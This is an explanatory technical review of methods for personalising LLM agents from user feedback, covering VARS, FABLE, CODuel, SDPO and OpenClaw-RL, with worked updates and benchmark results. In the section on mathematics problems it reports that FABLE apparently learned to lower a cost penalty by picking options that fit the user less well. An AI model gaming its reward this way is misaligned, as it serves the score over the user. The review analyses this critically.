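Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe VARS in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*. A small language model reads the recent conversation and turns any preference it finds into a card with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". In a test on labelled examples, this model found 97.5 per cent of the preferences, but only 37.7 per cent of what it extracted matched a label, so many of the stored cards are doubtful. VARS puts up to ten cards that apply to everything, such as an instruction always to answer in Chinese, straight into the prompt, and selects up to three of the others to add.

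For each request, VARS first finds the 64 cards that match it most closely. A fixed model called a reranker reads the request and the text of each card and gives the card a relevance score, s₀. VARS then adds a bonus that depends on the user:

s(card) = s₀(card) + z · v(card)

Here v is a list of 256 numbers representing the card, and z is a list of the same length representing the user. The bonus is positive when the two lists point in similar directions. Two users with the same cards and the same request can therefore get different cards in the prompt.

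The user's list is a weighted sum of two vectors:

z = 2 · z_long + 5 · z_short

The long-term vector starts at zero in the user's first session and carries over to every later one. The short-term vector resets to zero at the start of each session and shrinks by a tenth each turn, so feedback from ten turns ago has about a third of its original weight. Mara's lasting preference for brevity should end up in the long-term vector, while the effect of an unusual hurry this morning should end up in the short-term one.

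### A reward from the next message

VARS computes a reward r between −1 and 1 by searching the user's next message for words from a fixed list, so the user doesn't have to rate answers. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" count for up to +1. If the next message is about something else, VARS shrinks the reward, because a change of subject is weak evidence about the previous answer.

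The method takes little compute because it needs no extra call to a language model, but keywords are easy to misread. For example, a student who writes "explain why this proof is incorrect" isn't complaining. Language models also have trouble recognising feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn in 109 real conversations and asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. The model correctly classified 55.4 per cent of turns as praise, complaint or neither, and found only 35.9 per cent of the turns that contained feedback.

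In Liu and colleagues' data, more than half of the later user turns contained feedback, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing information, but praise was rare. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some people praised the model for complying with improper requests.

Real feedback can still be useful if a system reads its text. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) report in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that models fixed the problem a user had pointed out much more often when given the feedback. Language model judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one, which may have made feedback look less useful than it is. VARS keeps some of this content, because a complaint that states a preference can become a new card, but it updates its vectors using only the numerical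 score.

### Was retrieval to blame?

A bad reward may have nothing to do with the cards. If Mara writes "redo" because the summary contains a wrong figure, changing which cards VARS retrieves won't help. VARS therefore multiplies each update by a gate g, an estimate of how much of the reward is due to retrieval. Hao and colleagues set its values by hand.

| Reward from the next message | Match between the retrieved cards and the request | Gate |
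|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | Poor | 0.9 |
| Strongly negative | Good | 0.2 |
| Strongly positive | Good | 0.6 |
| Strongly positive | Poor | 0.3 |
| Anything else | Any | 0.5 |

The reasoning is that if VARS supplied relevant cards and the answer was still bad, the language model probably made the mistake. This reasoning fails when a card is relevant but out of date. Avery's old note about herbal tea matches a request for a favourite drink perfectly, so when Avery complains about getting tea, the gate is 0.2 and VARS hardly learns from the complaint. VARS can add a card about coffee, but it has no step for rewriting or removing the old one.

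The update follows REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient. For the long-term vector it is

change in z_long = 0.01 · g · (r − b) · (v_chosen − v_expected)

The baseline b is a running average of the user's rewards, so someone who always says thanks doesn't keep pushing the vector in one direction. The vector v_chosen is the average of the cards that went into the prompt, and v_expected is the average of all the candidates, weighted by the probabilities that their scores imply. A reward above b moves the user's vector towards the chosen cards, and a reward below b moves it away. The short-term vector changes by the same rule, with 0.05 in place of 0.01.

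Suppose VARS has two cards with equal relevance scores and vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and room for only one. It picks the first, and Mara replies "thanks". The expected vector is (0.5, 0.5), so the last bracket is (0.5, −0.5). With r = 1, b = 0 and g = 0.6, the long-term vector becomes (0.003, −0.003) and the short-term vector becomes (0.015, −0.015). Their weighted sum z is (0.081, −0.081), which raises the first card's probability from 50 to about 54 per cent. In the next session the short-term vector resets to zero, so the probability falls to 50.3 per cent. Since VARS always takes the cards with the highest scores, a bonus this small matters only when two cards are almost tied.

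### Sixty users over sixty sessions

Hao and colleagues tested VARS on a benchmark that Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) introduced in *MultiSessionCollab*. A language model plays a user who needs help with a problem and keeps a draft answer that the agent can't see. The user adds to the draft only when a reply is helpful and in the preferred style. Otherwise the user restates the preference, which takes up one of the session's ten turns. This rule deliberately penalises agents that ignore preferences, so it should favour agents that remember them. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people can often use an answer whose style they dislike.

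In the VARS test, 60 simulated users each had 60 sessions of mathematics or programming and an average of 43 preferences. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One of the agents compared with VARS, the reflection agent, wrote a summary of what it had learnt after each session and added it to later prompts. A session timed out if the turns ran out before the task was complete. The last column gives the average number of tokens the user wrote per session, as a measure of effort.

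| Agent | Success | Timeouts | User tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Written reflections | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Past conversations in the prompt | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Plain retrieval (VARS without user vectors) | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All cards in the prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

VARS succeeded more often than written reflections, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.276). Its users wrote about 7 per cent less (p = 0.021), and fewer sessions timed out (p = 0.046). These tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, so the reduction in user writing would be just significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the reduction in timeouts would not be significant.

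The agent with no memory did almost as well as the one with reflections, so success depended mostly on the model's ability to solve the problems. Plain retrieval did worse than no memory. As cards accumulated, the retrieval agent tried to satisfy too many preferences at once, or asked for clarification instead of solving the problem. Yet its users wrote the fewest tokens, so a low count doesn't always mean a session went well. Mehri and colleagues measured effort differently, by how often the user had to enforce a preference. VARS had a slightly higher enforcement rate per turn than written reflections (0.186 against 0.175), but the difference wasn't significant.

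Unlike VARS, the reflection method has been tested with real people, and the results give it some support. Mehri and colleagues had 19 participants work with an agent over three sessions of coding, writing and problem-solving, and found that memory improved the collaboration. The participants also noticed that the agent had trouble applying preferences from one kind of task to another.

### How much the vectors contributed

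VARS differs from plain retrieval only in its user vectors, so the vectors should explain why timeouts fell from 44.3 to 26.4 per cent. The long-term vector is an unlikely cause because its average length was only 0.0033 after 60 sessions. If the card vectors have a length of about 1, the long-term bonus could change a card's odds by less than 1 per cent, and most of the improvement would have to come from the short-term vector, which is reset at the end of each session. VARS keeps most of its long-term information about a user in the cards.

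Hao and colleagues also compared the long-term vectors of different users. Pairs with similar preferences had slightly more similar vectors, but the correlation across all pairs was 0.04 and not statistically significant.

A smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, covering ten users with 15 sessions each, removed the vectors one at a time. The full system succeeded in 74.0 per cent of sessions, compared with 70.0 per cent for the version without vectors, a difference of six sessions out of 150. The full system timed out in 10.7 per cent of sessions and the version without vectors in 14.0 per cent, a much smaller gap than in the main test.

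When Hao and colleagues recalculated the updates from this test's logs without the gate, the long-term vectors became about 5.5 times as long and pointed in quite different directions. The gate therefore has a large influence on what VARS learns. They didn't run the agent with the ungated vectors, so it isn't known whether its answers would have been worse, or by how much. Removing half the negative keywords changed nothing. Hao and colleagues count this as robustness, but it may just mean that the simulated users never used those words.

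### Bandits: feedback on one choice at a time

FABLE works on a wider set of decisions. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each request as a contextual bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of machines has to find the best one by playing, and sees only what the chosen machine pays. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information about the situation before each choice. An assistant likewise sees only how the user reacts to the action it chose. If it checks with Tom before booking a train and he is pleased, it never finds out how he would have reacted if it had booked without asking.

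Personalisation systems have long used bandit algorithms. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes one that chooses news stories for readers and updates its estimates much as FABLE does.

For each request, FABLE chooses how to use memory, how to gather information and how to respond. Its full catalogue has five memory options (from none to a summary of the user's profile), six ways of gathering information (including web search, running code and asking the user) and six response styles, which makes 180 combinations. Each reaction from the user applies to only one of them. If FABLE treated the combinations as unrelated, it would have to learn separately, for each pairing of memory option and response style, that Tom dislikes needless questions.

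It therefore describes each combination by a list of features, φ. Each option has its own feature, and other features represent pairs of options or options in particular types of task. With ten types of task, the full catalogue has 254 features, whereas estimating every combination separately for each type would require 1,800 estimates.

FABLE predicts feedback on a scale from −1 to 1:

expected feedback = default score − cost + φ · θ

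The developer fixes the default score and the cost in advance. In Jin and colleagues' example settings, confirming first scores 0.20 when a task looks risky, and the cost is 0.12 for asking the user and 0.08 for a web search. Only θ, which represents how this user differs from the default, changes with feedback, so FABLE doesn't have to use Tom's few reactions to relearn that risky actions call for care. If the default and cost predict 0.1 for an action and the feedback is 0.7, FABLE learns from the residual, which is the difference of +0.6.

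The agent receives the chosen combination as an instruction in its prompt, so FABLE works with commercial models whose internals are hidden. *OLIVIA* (2026) instead places a bandit inside the agent. The last layer of a language model scores each possible action by multiplying the network's internal state by a fixed list of weights. OLIVIA replaces those weights with ones it can adjust from feedback. This requires access to the internal state, and according to Jin and colleagues, OLIVIA learns one policy for all users.

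### Two updates worked by hand

FABLE stores a Gaussian distribution over θ, with a best estimate μ and a precision matrix Λ, which records how certain the estimate is. After an action with features φ and residual y, the update is

Λ ← Λ + φφᵀ/σ²

h ← h + φy/σ²

μ = Λ⁻¹h

The noise variance σ² measures how much feedback varies for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences. The larger it is, the less weight each reaction gets.

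Take just two features, "concise" and "asks first". Let Λ start as the identity matrix, h and μ as zero, and σ² as 1. Mara's assistant asks her a question and then gives a concise answer, so φ = (1, 1), and the residual is +0.6. Writing the rows of a matrix one after the other, separated by a semicolon, the update gives

Λ = (2, 1; 1, 2), h = (0.6, 0.6), μ = (0.2, 0.2)

The two features share the credit equally, because nothing distinguishes them yet. Next time the assistant gives a concise answer without asking, so φ = (1, 0), and the residual is −0.4:

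Λ = (3, 1; 1, 2), h = (0.2, 0.6), μ = (−0.04, 0.32)

The estimate for asking rises from 0.2 to 0.32, although the assistant didn't ask anything the second time. The first reaction was evidence only about asking and concision together, as represented by the 1s off the diagonal of Λ. Concision then did badly alone, so asking became the better explanation for the earlier success.

FABLE can now also predict the residual for a combination it has never tried. For a longer answer after a question, φ is (0, 1) and the expected residual is 0.32. A learner that estimated each combination separately would have 0.3 for the first combination, −0.2 for the second and still zero for the untried one.

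FABLE can also shift credit for the wrong reason. If Mara's second reaction was bad because the answer contained an error, FABLE still shifts credit from concision to asking. If the assistant always asks before giving a concise answer, FABLE can't separate the effects of the two however much feedback it gets, and with repeated residuals of +0.6 both estimates approach 0.3. FABLE also assigns credit only to its own choices, so it can't tell which sentence of an answer annoyed Mara. That would require token-level credit.

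Like PReF, FABLE gives old reactions as much weight as new ones. If it has recorded 20 residuals of +0.6 for concise answers and Mara then starts to prefer long ones, it would take 20 residuals of −0.6 to bring the estimate back to zero. VARS's short-term vector adapts faster, but it loses what it has learnt at the end of the session.

### Stated preferences as evidence

A new user can state some preferences at the start, a step Jin and colleagues call onboarding. FABLE converts each statement into a made-up observation with a chosen weight and adds it to the same totals. If Mara says she likes concise answers, FABLE might record a residual of +1 on (1, 0) with the weight of four real reactions. Her starting estimate for concision is then 4/5, or 0.8, and four residuals of −1 would bring it back to 0. A rule in a prompt would not change, however often her reactions contradicted it.

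FABLE can also write a learned preference back into the notes that the agent reads, a step Jin and colleagues call promotion. It does so only when the confidence interval for the preference excludes zero. FABLE checks this after every request, and the interval accounts for the repeated checks, which would otherwise make it more likely to promote a preference by chance.

### Exploring only among permitted actions

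An assistant that always chose the action with the highest estimate might never discover that Tom likes something else, but constant experimenting would annoy him. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes this trade-off. FABLE handles it with Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. At each request, FABLE draws a random θ from its distribution and takes the action that would be best if the draw were correct. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

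After Mara's two reactions, the distribution for "asks first" has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.77. If defaults and costs are equal, about 66 per cent of draws favour asking. As reactions accumulate, the distribution narrows and experiments become rarer.

Some experiments are unacceptable, however. Tom may have forbidden the assistant to read his past conversations, or his employer may require confirmation before any payment. FABLE removes forbidden actions before it draws or scores anything, because an unusually optimistic random draw could outweigh even a large penalty in the score. It relies on the surrounding software to supply the list of permitted actions and doesn't check that the list is right. The software should also block access to anything forbidden, because FABLE's choice reaches the agent as an instruction, which the agent may not follow.

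Jin and colleagues prove that if a user keeps memory switched off, FABLE can't learn from feedback which kind of memory that user would prefer. If Tom switches it on a year later, FABLE can rely only on what he said at the start.

### What the regret bound promises

Regret is the total expected feedback a learner loses by not always choosing the best permitted action. If the best action for a request would earn 0.5 on average and the chosen one earns 0.3, that request adds 0.2 to the regret. Jin and colleagues adapt a proof from Agrawal and Goyal's *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012) to allow for the default score, onboarding and the changing list of permitted actions. They show that, with high probability, FABLE's regret after n requests grows no faster than d^(3/2) · √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Quadrupling the number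 of requests therefore doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per request.

The guarantee assumes that the user's preferences stay the same and that the features can express them. It is also too loose to be informative about one person. With 254 features, d^(3/2) is about 4,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the worst possible regret of 2 per request only after about four million requests.

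The proof also requires much wider random draws than the evidence suggests. For a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability, the draws for Mara's third request would be about 8.6 times as wide. The share of draws that favour asking would then fall from 66 to 52 per cent, which is close to chance.

### Results in simulated customer service

In their main test, Jin and colleagues ran FABLE on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The agent uses software tools to solve a simulated customer's problem, and the customer can sometimes use tools too. Opus 4.8 played both agent and customer in four areas: airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. FABLE could choose from two memory options, three ways of gathering information and three styles. Each simulated user had one of two profiles, preferring either concise answers or some explanation.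 Judging by the numbers of users and tasks, FABLE learned from about ten tasks per user in each area before Jin and colleagues stopped the learning and tested it on new tasks.

The alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and measures only whether answer length suited the assigned profile. The table shows the full system's advantage over each alternative, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| FABLE compared with | Alignment | Task success |
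|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | +0.281 (0.210 to 0.354) | +0.017 (−0.046 to 0.079) |
| FABLE without onboarding | +0.163 (0.128 to 0.199) | +0.042 (−0.017 to 0.100) |
| FABLE without online learning | +0.024 (0.003 to 0.045) | 0.000 (−0.063 to 0.058) |
| FABLE without promotion | +0.031 (0.012 to 0.048) | +0.025 (−0.029 to 0.079) |
| A separate estimate for each combination | +0.022 (0.004 to 0.038) | +0.004 (−0.046 to 0.054) |

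FABLE made the agent's answers fit the profiles much better, raising the score from 0.435 to 0.717. The test didn't show that FABLE helped the agent solve more problems, and it couldn't rule out a loss of more than two percentage points. With FABLE, the agent's success rate fell from 85.0 to 73.3 per cent on airline tasks and rose from 48.3 to 61.7 per cent on telecoms tasks.

Much of the improvement came from onboarding, when FABLE received the user's assigned profile. The alignment score measured how well the answers fitted that same profile. Typing the preference into the agent's prompt might have worked as well, but the test didn't include that comparison.

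Learning from feedback added only 0.024, including the effect of promotion. A version that learnt but didn't promote scored 0.686, slightly below the 0.693 of the version that never learnt. Learning probably matters more when the user hasn't stated a preference. Without onboarding, FABLE reached 0.553, compared with 0.463 for the default score alone, though Jin and colleagues give no interval for this difference.

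The feedback made learning hard. The benchmark calculated it from task success, alignment and cost, not directly from the customer's reactions. The feedback differed by 1.5 points between solving and failing a task, but by 0.5 between the worst and best possible alignment. With about ten tasks per user, luck in solving them could easily hide the effect of a shorter answer.

### Where the learning helped and where it hurt

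With a cleaner signal, FABLE learns quickly. Jin and colleagues gave it 20 factual questions, half about current information and half about stable facts, and rewarded it for searching the web only when the question was about current information. It chose correctly 18 times, compared with 14 for a version that didn't learn, and made no mistakes on the last ten questions. With so few questions, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.22).

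On mathematics problems, FABLE's online learning raised the average reward from 0.235 to 0.366 but lowered alignment, which measures how well the answers fit the user, from 0.779 to 0.711. The test used one simulated user with three preferences about explanations. The feedback combined correctness and fit, minus a penalty that was higher for more elaborate options. Without the penalty, alignment was 0.784, so FABLE had probably learnt to reduce the penalty by choosing options that fit the user less well. Putting the user's profile in the prompt gave the best alignment, 0.795.

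Jin and colleagues also ran FABLE on the household and shopping tasks from the PAHF experiments, with 20 simulated users and 30 rounds each. It succeeded in 7.8 per cent of household tasks and 13.3 per cent of shopping tasks, compared with 5.5 and 7.7 per cent for the default score alone. The set-up differed from PAHF's own tests, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The low rates are consistent with FABLE's design, because FABLE can learn that Avery likes the agent to ask first but needs a separate store of notes to record that Avery likes coffee.

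### Starting from what earlier users liked

FABLE learns about each user from scratch, apart from onboarding. CODuel, a related system, uses data from earlier users to improve its first guess about a new one. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested it on a tutor with six teaching styles, each written as a fixed prompt. For each question, CODuel picked two styles, and a simulated student chose between the two resulting answers. Each student left after 24 questions.

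CODuel fits a distribution to the preferences of past students, uses it as the starting point for the next student and updates it after every choice. Across three groups of 350 students, this reduced regret by 23 to 26 per cent compared with learning about each student alone, not counting the regret from always having to show a second answer. The reduction grew from about 15 per cent among the first quarter of students to about 30 per cent among the last quarter.

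The starting point has to describe how much people differ, as well as what they like on average. Two rival methods learnt only the average preference and, for one group of students, did worse than learning about each student separately, probably because the average fitted few of them. CODuel guards against this by using the shared distribution only while that distribution predicts past students' choices better than individual learning. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, CODuel did about as well as individual learning, but its regret was 13 per cent higher without this check.

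## Changing the model's weights from one user's replies: SDPO and OpenClaw-RL

Unlike VARS and FABLE, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) changes the language model's weights, and it uses the full text of the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations, without ratings, a reward model or a stronger model to learn from. The method relies on language models' existing ability to write a better answer after reading a complaint about the last one.

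### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Suppose Tom asks for an email to a client, the model writes one that begins "Hey", and Tom replies, "Rewrite this in a formal tone." An ordinary chatbot would write a second draft but carry nothing over to the next conversation. SDPO adds Tom's reply to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model then computes how probable each token of the first draft would have been with the reply included, without generating any new text.

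The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one:

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's reply, y_i is the token and y_<i is the sequence of tokens before it. If "Hey" had a probability of 0.30 without Tom's reply and 0.03 with it, it scores ln(0.03 / 0.30), or −2.30. If the draft had begun with "Dear" and the reply had raised that word's probability from 0.20 to 0.60, "Dear" would have scored +1.10. A token whose probability the reply doesn't change scores zero.

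This assigns credit much more finely than RLHF. If Mara likes a summary apart from its closing caveats and writes "drop the caveats", the words that open the caveats should score well below zero and the rest close to zero. An agent's decisions are also made of tokens, so "you should have asked me before sending that" can lower the score of the command that sent the email without lowering the score of the email's wording.

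Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at the scores for 24 example conversations. When the user asked for a more formal email, the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. When the user followed an email request with an unrelated arithmetic problem, the scores stayed near zero, so SDPO can tell feedback from a change of subject without a keyword list like the one in VARS. However, some changes of subject produced slightly positive scores, as if moving on were mild approval.

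SDPO's scores are local, however, because it judges each token given the words before it in the old answer. If a summary opens with "Here are the nine main findings", a ninth finding remains likely even after Mara has complained about the length, because the opening said there would be nine. The word "nine" should be penalised, but the calculation doesn't include the shorter summary that a different opening would have led to.

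### From scores to weights

SDPO uses the scores in a policy gradient, which raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to that token's score. As in Cursor's training with hints, the model given the user's reply in effect acts as a teacher, and the model without the reply learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Both are the same network, so the method is a form of self-distillation.

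In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues score only the tokens that the model actually wrote, which is simple but ignores the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. Suppose the email could have started with "Hey" (0.30), "Dear" (0.20) or "Hello" (0.50), and that Tom's reply changes these to 0.03, 0.60 and 0.37 in the teacher. The model wrote "Hey". In a simplified update that adjusts the network's raw scores for the three words directly, with a step of 0.1, "Hey" falls from 30 to about 25 per cent. Most of the difference goes to "Hello", which rises to about 55 per cent because it was already more likely than "Dear". "Dear" barely moves, although the teacher gave it the highest probability. Scoring all three words would have raised "Dear" by the largest proportion.

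The paper proves that the one-token version gives, on average, the same update as the full calculation. This is more reassuring when training on thousands of conversations than when training on one person who writes a few emails a week.

### The link to what the user wants

RLHF trains a model to raise a reward, and SDPO has no reward to raise. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer an idealised argument that it raises one anyway, namely the user's hidden reward r(x, y) for an answer. They assume that a user chooses replies partly by how common they are and partly by how much the user values them:

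p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

They also assume that the model treats the reply as evidence in the way that Bayes' rule prescribes, multiplying its original probability for an answer by the chance that this answer would have drawn this reply. Averaged over possible replies, the log-ratio for a whole answer is then

E[log (π(y | x, o) / π(y | x))] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of the replies add up to one.

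The paper presents this as intuition, and real users and networks don't closely fit either assumption. The formula is also weaker than it seems, because Z depends on the answer. If one summary is worth 5 points to Mara whatever she writes next, and another is worth 1, then log Z is 5 for the first and 1 for the second, and both score zero. Value raises an answer's score only if it affects which reply the user sends. The case for SDPO therefore depends on its experiments.

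### Two hundred interactions with a simulated user

In the main personalisation test, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, responded to prompts from a collection of Reddit posts. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, played a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent of the time after 200. SDPO updated the weights once every 16 interactions, so it had made about three updates by the first comparison and about twelve by the second.

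An independent test found similar results. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used this kind of self-distillation to train three newer small models on simulated users' replies. The trained models won 84.5 to 89.0 per cent of comparisons with their base models, averaged over checkpoints from 50 to 250 interactions.

These win rates are high partly because the base model had no information about the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested the base model with the user's full profile in its prompt. SDPO matched this version, and beat it for some profiles, even though it used only the user's replies. But if the system already has a sentence describing the user, adding it to the prompt can achieve on the first request roughly what SDPO needs dozens of interactions to achieve. The similar results are unsurprising, since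 SDPO's teacher is itself a model with the user's words in its prompt. SDPO can probably overtake the prompted model because its weight updates accumulate from one reply to the next.

The test didn't include an agent that writes its own notes from the same replies. Such an agent might have done well, because the simulated user was unusually helpful. The simulated user was told to comment very briefly, and only on whether the answer suited its profile. Qwen3-8B also served as the judge. Its prompt included the same profile and told it to ignore factual correctness, so a model that became more casual and less accurate would have won just as often.

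Real users' replies are harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, informative about the fault and possible to act on. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0 per cent of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4 per cent of tasks from real conversations. They also ran SDPO on stored feedback from a simulated user whose demands were less narrowly about style. One model's average score rose from 49.17 to 49.56, and another's fell from 49.81 to 48.69.

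### Reversal and forgetting

Preference drift is a serious worry with weight updates, because nobody can find an old preference in the weights and delete it. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the simulated user switched, after 250 interactions, from wanting concise, casual answers to detailed, professional ones. The model soon unlearnt the old style and settled on the new one.

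SDPO learns from the user's reactions to the model's current answers and, unlike FABLE, keeps no store of old reactions that new ones have to outweigh. When the style is completely wrong, each of the user's replies contains a strong correction. The user still has to send those corrections and put up with poor answers in the meantime, whereas PAHF aims to rewrite a note after a single correction.

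A system may also need to keep old preferences while learning new ones. In another test, Qwen3-8B was trained on three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The first was for no emojis, the second for no empty praise or closing pleasantries, and the third for short, plain text without heavy formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and judged the results, because smaller models had proved too unreliable at both. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learnt the later ones.

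This result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy test of memory. All three preferences favour plainer answers, so practice at one may help with the others. A harder test would teach the model Tom's preferences for emails, spend 500 interactions on travel plans and then go back to emails. The paper reports no tests of general ability for these personalised models, so a gradual loss of skill in, say, mathematics could have gone unnoticed.

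However, in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation on raw conversation history worked well early on for some models and then got worse as the history grew. Results were more stable when the model kept a list of hypotheses about the user, revised it regularly and read it during training. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) trained models with SDPO in successive stages on different data and found that performance dropped significantly when the data changed. Changing the order of the stages only partly prevented this. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores whole answers, generalised better. These results show that detailed credit for each token does not prevent forgetting. The size of the effect may not carry over to matters of style, because the experiments used problems with known solutions, such as mathematics, where the teacher sees a correct solution instead of a user's reply.

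### The same rule applied to 14,000 conversations

SDPO's formula does not depend on who sent the reply. The same update is personal when every reply comes from Tom and only Tom uses the resulting model, and is population-level training when the replies come from thousands of people. The choice of update rule is therefore separate from the choice of whether to train a model for one person or for many, though papers on personalisation often present them together.

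Kleine Buening and colleagues tried the pooled version on about 14,000 stored conversations with real people, which supplied about 50,000 replies. They chose conversations that contained signs of feedback. The table shows the results for two models, with a further test on randomly chosen conversations. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations | Qwen3-4B before | After selected conversations |
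|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on everything after training on the selected conversations. The smaller one improved a great deal on general requests but got worse at mathematics and code, as did the larger one when trained on unfiltered data. This fits the paper's suggestion that SDPO works best when the model can already interpret a follow-up well.

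The answers in these conversations came from older OpenAI models, so the data was off-policy. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The gains from SDPO must therefore have come from the users' replies.

Pooling raises a problem of scope that is easy to miss with a single user. One message can contain both a correction that everyone would want and a request that applies only to the current task. If Mara writes "the revenue figure is wrong, and make it shorter, I'm about to go into a meeting", SDPO trains both changes into the model's default behaviour. Li and colleagues split each message into parts and use self-distillation only for the parts that any valid answer would have to satisfy. A separate adapter learns when optional refinements apply, and parts with no clear lesson don't affect the weights. In real conversations, only about a fifth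 of the parts were necessary corrections, more than two fifths were optional refinements, and the rest provided no reliable training signal. Their method raised the two models' average scores to 55.85 and 53.22, well above SDPO's.

Pooled training can also teach a model how to learn about people. Hwang and colleagues trained models on the flight choices of 624 users, with notes about each user's likely preferences in the prompt. Before this training, models predicted the final choice correctly about 41 per cent of the time without notes and 46 per cent with them. Trained models given notes averaged about 71 per cent. All users shared the same weights, and the notes held the information specific to each user.

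### OpenClaw-RL: a score and a hint

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and can read files and run programs. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the assistant's model while people use it. The assistant sends its requests to a server that hosts the model. Each new request also contains the response to the model's last action, which may be a message from the user, the output of a program or an error.

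OpenClaw-RL extracts two kinds of signal from that reaction. The evaluative signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1 from a judge, another language model. The judge is told to treat thanks or steady progress as good and a request to redo, correct or rephrase something as bad. This signal is available for almost every action, but every token of the response gets the same score.

The directive signal works much like SDPO. The judge decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, and the system compares the model's token probabilities with and without that hint. SDPO puts the user's raw message in the prompt instead of a hint. A clear hint can save the model from interpreting "no, not like that", but a judge that misreads the message will write the wrong hint. This signal is rarer, because a reply like "thanks, looks good" contains nothing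 to correct.

The system adds the two training losses with equal weight. To reduce the risk of unstable updates, it generates three hints and picks the one that least changes the model's set of most likely tokens. It also limits each log-ratio to between −1 and +1, because a few extreme tokens can otherwise dominate an update. The scores of −2.30 and +1.10 in Tom's email would become −1 and +1.

OpenClaw-RL also compares the probabilities of the model's four most likely tokens at each position, whereas SDPO scores only the token the model wrote. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw-RL needed an average of 31.0 sessions to learn a preference when it scored only the written token, 10.3 when it compared four tokens, and 9.8 when it compared 20.

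Training runs asynchronously. One part of the system answers requests, another judges earlier answers, and a third updates the weights, so users don't have to wait for training to finish. The system switches to the new weights at set intervals, which in the personal-agent tests meant after every 16 scored samples, so a user who corrects the assistant may get several more answers from the old weights.

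### Three users and one model

In those tests, Qwen3-32B played three users who worked with the assistant on school mathematics. A student wanted solutions without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!" The users never stated their preferences in the first message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the model's first response to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

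The table gives the average over the three users and five trials. Cognee, like Mem0, is a memory system that leaves the weights alone.

| Method | All three users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The headline figure of about ten sessions is from the first column, where all three users trained and shared one model. When each user had a separate model, OpenClaw-RL needed 15.0 sessions on average, practically the same as the memory systems. It was clearly slower than Mem0 for the student (19.2 sessions against 13.4) but faster for the teaching assistant (11.8 against 16.0). So the experiment gives little reason to think that learning one person's preferences takes less feedback with weight updates than with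 written memory.

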